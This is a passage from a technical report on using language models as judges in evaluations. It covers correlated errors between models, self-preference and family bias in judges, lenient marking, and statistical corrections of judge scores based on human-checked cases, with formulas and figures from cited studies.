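Most of these models belong to the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3 or earlier. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 newer and older models from 20 providers, including versions of GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, different models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if each model picked among the wrong options at random. They then estimated from the other models' answers how strongly each question led models to the same mistake. After they adjusted for this, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than expected, though part of the excess exists because some questions are hard for nearly every model.

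The figure can be even higher in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Whether prompted judges favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read and marked written answers. They first needed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, since any two accurate models agree on most questions. Their measure is called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, and has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

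$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options. It is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. With $D$ for the set of questions, $O(x)$ for the options of question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ for the two models' probabilities for option $o$,

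$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Each unrelated model gives the correct option its average probability, $\bar{p}_1$ or $\bar{p}_2$, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}.$$

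A value of 0 means that two models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and higher values mean more similar mistakes. In the invented example, each question has four options and each model puts all its probability on one answer. The judge's CAPA is (0.656 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or 0.30, with the weaker model and 0.37 with the stronger one. The judge is more similar to the stronger model but still understates its accuracy. Similarity raises the score that a model of a given accuracy receives, but it doesn't determine whether that score is too high or too low.

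When a judge marks an answer right only if it matches its own, this follows from the algebra, because the judged accuracy equals the observed agreement. Goel and colleagues tested whether it also happens with prompted judges. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 subjects, and asked each question in two forms. They used the multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. In the other form, the models wrote out their answers, and nine judges marked these right or wrong without a reference answer.

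Judges' scores correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Accuracy could explain much of this correlation, so the researchers computed partial correlations, which measure the association left after controlling for accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, and all nine were statistically significant. Prompted judges seem to behave somewhat like the matching rule.

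In one case, similarity apparently reversed a ranking. Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice form of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%, but Qwen2.5 72B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen2.5 7B, accepted 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Shared errors are unlikely to fully explain acceptance rates so far above the models' multiple-choice accuracy. The judge probably also accepted plausible wrong answers that it would not have given itself.

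The study shows only an association. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

To see how similarity changes as models improve, they also sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. CAPA assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, which Tieman and Markou found to be false, so its values are too high. But Tieman and Markou's own measure, which drops the assumption, ranks pairs of models in almost the same order as CAPA, so the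 trend would probably remain after the correction.

### The argument in steps

The case against relying on an unaided judge rests on four claims:

- Without a reference answer, a judge decides whether a reply is right largely by what it would answer itself.
- The judge would answer some of the questions wrongly.
- On those questions, the judged model often gives the same wrong answer.
- Nothing else in the evaluation catches the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

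If all four are true, the judge will consistently accept some wrong answers, and repeating the judging will not reveal them. Defenders of model judges can reply that checking is easier than solving, that a reference answer or a stronger judge removes the problem, or that a judge from another company will make different mistakes.

### Checking an answer and producing one

A judge can catch an error that it would have made itself if checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, it is easier to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 than to find those factors. Goel and colleagues accept that model judges are promising for such tasks, but suggest that a judge's similarity to the model it grades might still affect its verdicts through shared preferences in style.

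Many questions have no shortcut for checking an answer. To check the year two countries signed a treaty, a judge has to know the year or look it up. Kim and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, and Goel and colleagues used its harder successor. Both tests include many recall questions, so their figures probably overstate the problem of shared errors for tasks such as programming, where a judge with the right tools can run the code.

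A judge that is able to check an answer may still fail to do so properly. Early on, for example, GPT-4 accepted some wrong solutions to mathematics problems that it could solve. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a remedy in which the judge answers the question first and then uses its own answer as a reference. Judges became much better at spotting wrong replies to questions they had answered correctly, but worse on questions they had answered wrongly, because they marked down correct replies that differed from their faulty reference. The remedy makes a judge behave more like the matching rule, so it suits judges that are already very accurate on the subject. Reasoning at length before the verdict may have a similar effect, since the judge often solves the problem along the way.

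*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested checking alone. The researchers asked 15 open models whether fixed claims were true and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. The models answered yes too readily, so the researchers raised the threshold for counting an answer as a yes. Two models then both accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were unrelated, so models share errors in checking too. The researchers read each verdict from a single word, without letting the models reason first, so a judge that works through a claim step by step might do better.

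The extreme case is a model that judges its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, by having each produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then tried to answer it. Agreement between the two steps, corrected for chance, averaged 0.89 when the models gave one valid example of a concept and 0.60 when they listed several.

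On clinical cases in which physicians had confirmed mistakes by language models, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes. This is a correlation across only ten models. One possible explanation is that a model with a settled misconception applies it both when writing an answer and when checking it. If so, passing the model's own check would be poor evidence that an answer is right.

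### Reference answers and lenient marking

A judge given a correct reference answer can catch a wrong reply even if it would have given the same reply itself, because the reply won't match the reference. This usually works very well for questions with short, definite answers, but some questions have no reference answer, and a judge may override the one it is given.

With longer answers, a judge must also decide how much credit a partly correct answer deserves. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 math exam problems. They gave four judge models each problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme that allotted points to each step. They then compared the models' scores with those of expert graders, and had a second person mark 50 of the answers as a benchmark for the judges.

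| Grader | Same score as the expert | Two or more points away |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |
| Second person (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% |

In two of the four cases that the paper describes in detail, Gemini identified the student's main error but still gave far too many points. One student, simplifying a trigonometric function, replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 points out of 14, on the grounds that the later steps followed logically from the wrong function, while the expert gave it 2. In the other case, a student showed that a pattern held for the first few terms of a sequence but did not prove it in general, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini noted both faults but gave the answer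 10 points out of 14, while the expert gave it 5.

This failure has a different cause from a shared error. Gemini had access to the right answer and found the mistakes, but marked more leniently than the experts. It gave credit for correct work that followed from an earlier slip, as many examiners do, but the experts applied a different standard. Gemini differed from the expert by two or more points on 64 answers, and the most common disagreement, in 26 of them, was over how heavily to penalise an error.

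Predictably, more careful checking did not help with this problem. When Mao and colleagues added a separate verification step to the prompt, the share of Gemini's scores that were off by two or more points rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. When they showed the judge two marked answers to the same problem, both Gemini and Qwen remained below 40% exact agreement. A marking scheme that states how many points to deduct for each kind of error might help more, but the study did not test one.

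*RealMath-Eval* also reports a result that seems to count against shared errors. The same four judges marked 224 solutions that other language models had written to the same problems, and all four did better on these than on the students' answers. Gemini matched the expert's score on 67.6% of the model-written solutions. If judges generally missed the errors that language models make, they would be expected to do worse on the model-written solutions.

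The result is compatible with the mechanism for at least two reasons. The judges had reference solutions, so they had little need to rely on their own answers. The model-written solutions also came mostly from small models, whose mistakes a much stronger judge is less likely to share. The result does suggest that familiarity with how language models write can make a judge more accurate when it has a reference.

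### Stronger judges

The formula $e(s - r)$ shows why a stronger judge helps. A judge that matches answers and gets only 2% of the questions wrong cannot misstate any model's accuracy by more than 2 points. Goel and colleagues likewise found that partial correlations between similarity and score were mostly lower for the large judges than for the small ones, although Gemma 2 27B was an exception.

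A developer testing its newest model may have no stronger judge to use. Suppose that a judge and a model each answer 90% of the questions correctly, that both are wrong on 6%, and that they give the same wrong answer to 70% of those. The judge then accepts wrong answers on 4.2% of the questions and rejects right answers on 4%. It puts the model's accuracy at 90.2%, close to the true figure, but it has accepted 42% of the model's wrong answers. This judge would be fine for producing an overall score but poor for finding the model's mistakes or deciding which answers to reward in training.

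Strong models also make some errors that no other model in their class would catch. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed on the same roughly 3% of questions, more than the correlations between pairs had predicted. None of the 15 could have relied on its own answer to grade a reply to those questions.

A vendor's higher-tier model doesn't necessarily make different errors as a judge either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of rubric judge. The two kinds made correlated errors, even with the higher-tier language model from each vendor. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to high effort. Possible causes given in the paper include unstated marking conventions and disagreement among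 the human raters, so some of these errors may have had nothing to do with what the judges knew.

### Judges from other companies

Many evaluation teams choose a judge from a different company to avoid self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs too highly. This does much less to reduce shared errors. On Helm, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 points more often than otherwise comparable models from different companies.

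Later comparisons also found shared errors between models from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than their general leanings towards particular options would predict. The excess was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not for Claude Opus 4.7, for which only 12 questions were available. Both companies' models gave the shared wrong answers with high confidence, so discarding uncertain verdicts would not have removed them.

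*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and the paper cites earlier research in which their errors typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Correlations as high as the models' would limit how much a panel of judges could improve on a single judge.

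Even when a judge from another company does make less correlated errors, the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues show why with a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, that share is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the less correlated model accepted 26% of false claims instead of 20%, the share would return to 9.8%.

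Those two correlations are averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. The researchers measured them with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict. With one kind of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of judge matters far more than the choice of its family.

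Tieman and Markou propose a more direct way to find models that fail differently. They collected each model's replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's reply helped a program to compress another's, after adjusting for length and character mix. Replies with a similar structure compress well together. They then divided the pairs of models into five groups by this measure and compared how often the pairs in each group shared wrong answers on the benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so choosing a dissimilar judge might roughly halve the shared errors beyond chance.

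A team with some questions whose answers are known can measure the overlap directly. It can put the questions to both the judge and the model under test, pick out those the judge gets wrong, and count how often the model repeats the judge's answer and how often it answers correctly. These counts give $s$ and $r$ for that pair. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it grades.

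## Preference for a judge's own outputs

A judge may score its own answer above another model's because the answer is better, or because it contains a mistake that the judge would make again. Self-preference is any remaining tendency of the judge to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models, such as others from the same company.

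Research on the subject largely began with Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had models compare summaries of news articles, and fine-tuned some of them to change how well they recognised their own. Self-preference rose linearly with this ability, which the researchers took as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper suggested that shared errors were a simpler explanation, since a model will tend to agree with itself, as a person would if asked again.

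### Comparing outputs of equal quality

Of these explanations, the easiest to rule out is that the judge's own answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified. Harmful cases, in which a judge chose its own wrong answer, persisted, particularly on questions the judge answered poorly.

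A judge may choose its own answer over a better one without favouring its own work. Suppose a judge compares its answers to 100 questions with another model's, and its own answer is the worse one on 80 of them. If it cannot tell good answers from bad and guesses, it will choose its own about 50 times, though only 20 deserved to win. The excess of 30 comes from guessing, and the judge would choose bad answers from any other model just as often.

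The way to separate the two is to replace the judge's answer with another model's answer of the same quality and see whether the verdict changes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, did this for questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior. Write $s_J(x, a, b)$ for the probability that judge $J$ votes for answer $a$ over answer $b$ to question $x$. With $o_J$ for the judge's own answer, $o_K$ for another model's equally unsuccessful answer and $o_R$ for the better answer that both compete against, their measure is the average of

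$$s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R).$$

One study compared how often judges voted for their own bad answers with how often they voted for another model's bad answers, using 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies. The two rates were nearly equal, so this comparison removed, on average, 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have reported. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or rated its own answers more harshly than those of other models.

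Models varied widely around this average. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer over a right one 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 65.4% and the difference was 23.3 points. Larger models generally kept more of their self-preference after the correction, but they also made fewer mistakes to test it on (58 for Llama 3.3 70B).

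Shared errors could still explain part of the remainder, since the judge may reject another model's wrong answer if it differs from its own. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones, so a judge's agreement with its own conclusion probably doesn't fully explain the remainder.

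A reproduction of the 2024 summary experiment reversed its result. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. The reversal depends on GPT-5's judgments of quality, which determined which summaries counted as inferior. The earlier claim that reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference also looked weaker, because reasoning helped some judges but seemed to make Qwen models favour themselves more.

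### Twenty judges and their own answers

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so it is harder to establish that two replies are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the replies of 20 other models to 100 everyday requests on a scale from 0 to 10. They counted two replies as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

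Each of the 20 models then judged its own replies against equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own reply both times, which excludes choices based on position. As a baseline, they measured how often the model chose a given reply both times when neither reply was its own. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second:

$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{baseline}}.$$

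A separate test checked whether the models could judge at all. Each model saw 100 pairs of replies in which one was clearly better, and guessing would score 50%. The table gives five of the 20 results.

| Judge | Chose own reply both times | Baseline | Self-preference (points) | Correct on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
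| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight models favoured their own outputs, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. Llama 3.2 3B was neutral only because it almost never made the same choice when the order of the outputs changed.

Neither the quality of a model's own replies nor its accuracy on the clear cases predicted how fairly it judged. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate judge on the clear cases and also the most biased towards itself. Of the 13 models that got at least 80% of those cases right, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three fell in between. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the older DeepSeek-V3-0324's accuracy on the clear cases but favoured itself more, with a self-preference of 22.6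 points.

These figures may be too high, because some apparent self-preference may be a correct judgement that the outside models missed. The two outside models' scores for the same reply differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin that defined "equal". Three experts who sorted 1,000 replies into groups of equal quality agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, although the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases.

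The baseline also removes less of a judge's general preferences, such as one for long replies, than the paper suggests. It averages over many other models' replies, so it reflects how the judge treats a typical reply. A judge that favours lists and also writes more of them than other models would still get a positive score, even if it favoured everyone's lists equally. This matters for the claim that judges recognise their own writing, but hardly matters to someone who wants a fair ranking, since the judge's own model gains either way.

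To reduce self-preference, Yang, Hu and colleagues had the judge pick the better reply separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the reply that won on most of them. Across four of the models that favoured themselves most, this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose score fell by 69.9%; the other three improved by less than 20% on average. Even after that drop, LongCat would still favour itself by about 9 points. The method is easy to try because it needs only a new prompt, but a team would have to measure whether it works for its own judge.

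### What the judge is told about the author

A judge usually sees text without the author's name. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how telling a judge who the author is affects its scores. To remove writing style, they had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences instead of writing. Each model chose 20 sentences and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

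Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 gave its own 4.88 and the others 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. When they kept all ten judges and allowed for differences between them, they found no significant self-preference overall, although it varied a great deal from judge to judge. Like the results for the 20 models, this suggests that some judges favour themselves while others do the opposite.

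In the second experiment, the researchers paired the judge's selections with other models' selections that it had scored almost equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points, but this mostly shows that the pairing worked, since the researchers had matched the selections on the judge's earlier scores.

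Compared with their scores without labels, six judges scored selections labelled as their own higher and the rest lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the others. The effect partly carried over to research proposals, which the models had actually written, though another model had evened out the style. For these, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

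These results are strong evidence that the stated author can change a score even when the content stays the same. They are weaker evidence that judges show no self-preference without labels. A simple program could identify which model made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance, but a judge may find its own list of story ingredients much harder to recognise than its own prose.

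Some models are also less critical of a theorem when they appear to have proposed it. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, asked models to prove subtly false theorems and counted how often they produced a "proof". In one version, they edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the theorem itself. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were largely unaffected, but the weaker models accepted false theorems up to 15.6 points more often. Evaluation teams can avoid this problem by removing authors' names and grading in a fresh conversation. It is harder to avoid when a model revises its own draft, because the conversation usually shows whose draft it is.

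### Judges from the same family

Models in the same family share training data and methods, so a judge might also favour other models in its family. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) recommend reserving one family of models for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test. They add that some bias may remain, because different companies train their models on overlapping text.

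*BrokenMath* tested this directly and found almost no preference for models from the judge's own family. Petrov and colleagues graded the same replies with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and xAI's Grok-4-Fast. The table shows the share of false theorems that each model tried to prove, so lower is better.

| Model under test | Judged by GPT-5-mini | Judged by Grok-4-Fast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 28.7% |
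| o4-mini | 46.3% | 46.1% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| Grok-4 | 43.0% | 43.3% |

The largest difference, 0.4 points, is about two replies out of 501, and it went against Grok-4-Fast when it judged itself. But the task left little room for taste, because the judge saw the original true theorem beside the false one and only had to decide how the reply had dealt with the false one. Both judges had matched human labels at least 96% of the time on whether a reply went along with the false theorem. The result is good evidence that a clear question and a reference can make the choice of the judge's model family unimportant, but it is little evidence about tasks like grading essays.

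In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Belonging to the same family also didn't help a judge recognise the author's character. For a team choosing a judge for creative work, the judge's general tastes may therefore matter more than whether it shares the author's character or family.

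### Human and machine writing

Reserving one family of models for judging cannot help if language models in general prefer the way language models write. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *LitReview Arena*. They recruited 105 people who had experience writing AI papers to compare anonymous literature reviews, written by people or by nine AI systems, on topics they knew. When a human draft was compared with a machine draft and there was a clear winner, the experts preferred the human draft 77% of the time.

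The researchers then had Qwen3-235B judge 500 of the comparisons and calculated Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The experts' votes put the human drafts first of ten with 1,669 points, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 1,449. Qwen's verdicts put GPT-5.2 first with 2,490 and the human drafts eighth with 310.

When the human drafts are excluded, Qwen ranks the nine AI systems almost as the experts do, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped, so it was not generally unable to judge these reviews. Both swaps moved a Qwen system up one place, which could reflect a preference for its own model family, but the effect is tiny compared with how far the human drafts fell. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge mistook the fluency of machine writing for quality. That is plausible, but they did not vary the style while keeping the content fixed, so length or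 formatting could also be responsible.

Other judges agreed with the experts more closely than Qwen did. The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.64 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures cover the whole ranking and don't show where each judge placed the human drafts, but Qwen's extreme result is probably not typical of the strongest judges.

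Showing the judge examples of the experts' verdicts on similar reviews, along with research suggestions taken from human drafts, raised the correlation to 0.79 for Qwen and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Randomly chosen examples raised Qwen's correlation only to 0.63. Some of the gain may come from the suggestions, which show the judge what human drafts look like and could teach it to favour human writing. A test on human drafts that experts disliked would show whether the judge had learned the experts' standards or just this preference.

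## Correcting a judge's score with human-checked cases

A judge that makes mistakes can still yield an accurate average if someone knows how often it makes each kind of mistake. Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges.

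### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let $\theta$ be the share of a model's answers that are truly right, and $p$ the share that the judge accepts. As before, $q_1$ is the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The accepted answers consist of right answers that the judge correctly accepts and wrong answers that it fails to reject:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + \theta\,(q_0+q_1-1).$$

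Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The invented judge from the start of the report had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and accepted 60% of the answers. The formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%, which is the true rate. When only 10% of the answers were right, the same judge accepted 36%, and the formula corrects this to 10%. Without the correction, this judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%.

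The denominator is a standard measure of test quality called Youden's $J$. It equals the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 90% minus 30%, or 0.6. If the judge accepted both equally often, $J$ would be zero and its verdicts would contain no information about which answers were right. When $J$ is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the other numbers. Even at 0.6, a one-point error in the raw rate becomes a 1.7-point error in the corrected rate.

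Lee and colleagues also extend the formula to scales with more than two grades. This requires an error rate for every combination of true and assigned grade, so it takes many more checked cases.

### One correction for two models

The error rates in the formula have to be the judge's error rates on the model under test. Suppose that a second model also gets 50% of its answers right but shares more of the judge's mistakes, so the judge rejects only 60% of its wrong answers. The judge then accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65%, of this model's answers. With the correct specificity of 60%, the formula again gives 50%. With the 70% specificity measured on the first model, it gives (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 58%. Using the wrong specificity therefore makes the second model appear 8 points better than the first, compared with 5 points in the raw scores, although the two are equally accurate.

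A shared correction always widens the gap in this way. If the same error rates serve models A and B, the specificity cancels out of the difference between them:

$$\theta_B - \theta_A = \frac{p_B - p_A}{J}.$$

Any imperfect judge has a $J$ below 1, so the corrected gap is larger than the raw one. If $J$ is positive, the gap also keeps its direction. A shared correction therefore can't fix a wrong ranking and makes it look more decisive.

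Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the size of the error when a team borrows error rates from another model. If the judge's true sensitivity and specificity on the model under test differ from the borrowed ones by $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$, then

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J},$$

where $J$ comes from the borrowed rates. For the second model above, this is 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.60, or 8.3 points.

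Fiedler also tested shared corrections on real answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and two judges read each answer with the final letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the right option. The shared correction used the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new, unchecked one. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

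| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw gap | Shared correction | Separate corrections (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |

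The 95% intervals for all four shared corrections were entirely below zero, so each would have supported a confident claim that Qwen was better. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed this false confidence, but in biology the intervals became too wide to be useful.

Shared mistakes were probably not the main cause here. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but 74.6% of Gemma's, while its specificity was low for both. Gemma 4 31B rejected right answers from Gemma 3 just as often, although the two models are from the same family. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, since a model can choose the right option after poor reasoning. The formula is equally wrong whatever makes the error rates differ.

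Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before using one correction for both. This would have given a clear warning in biology, where Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, but not in math, where the differences in $J$ were small enough to be due to chance. The check also needs human labels for both models, so it requires much of the labelling that a shared correction was meant to avoid.

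The same problem arises when a study compares prompts instead of models. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examined an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims in replies about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. However, each rate came from a few dozen replies at most, and the differences were not statistically significant.

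Better evidence comes from 300 matched cases. Based on the scorer's labels, insisting on the model's own certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral request to reconsider. The increase was only 2.3 points based on the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. Those reference labels came from another language model, so the result shows that two automatic classifiers gave different estimates of the effect, but only suggests which was right.

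### How many cases people need to check

In practice a team has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a human-checked set, and this adds uncertainty to the corrected score. Lee and colleagues derive how much. If the judge grades $n$ answers, and people separately check $m_1$ right answers and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

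The first term in the numerator comes from the limited number of graded answers, and the other two come from the limited number of human-checked ones. The published interval also adjusts slightly for small samples.

Suppose that the invented judge grades 1,000 answers and that people check 100 right and 100 wrong ones. The corrected score is then 50%, plus or minus about 10 points. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 60%, plus or minus 3 points, which excludes the true rate. Even having the judge grade an unlimited number of answers would only shrink the corrected score's margin from 10 points to 9. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true accuracies, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

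The human-checked set does not have to contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If most of a model's answers are right, the judge's errors on right answers affect the score more, so it pays to measure them more precisely. For a judge with low error rates, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}.$$

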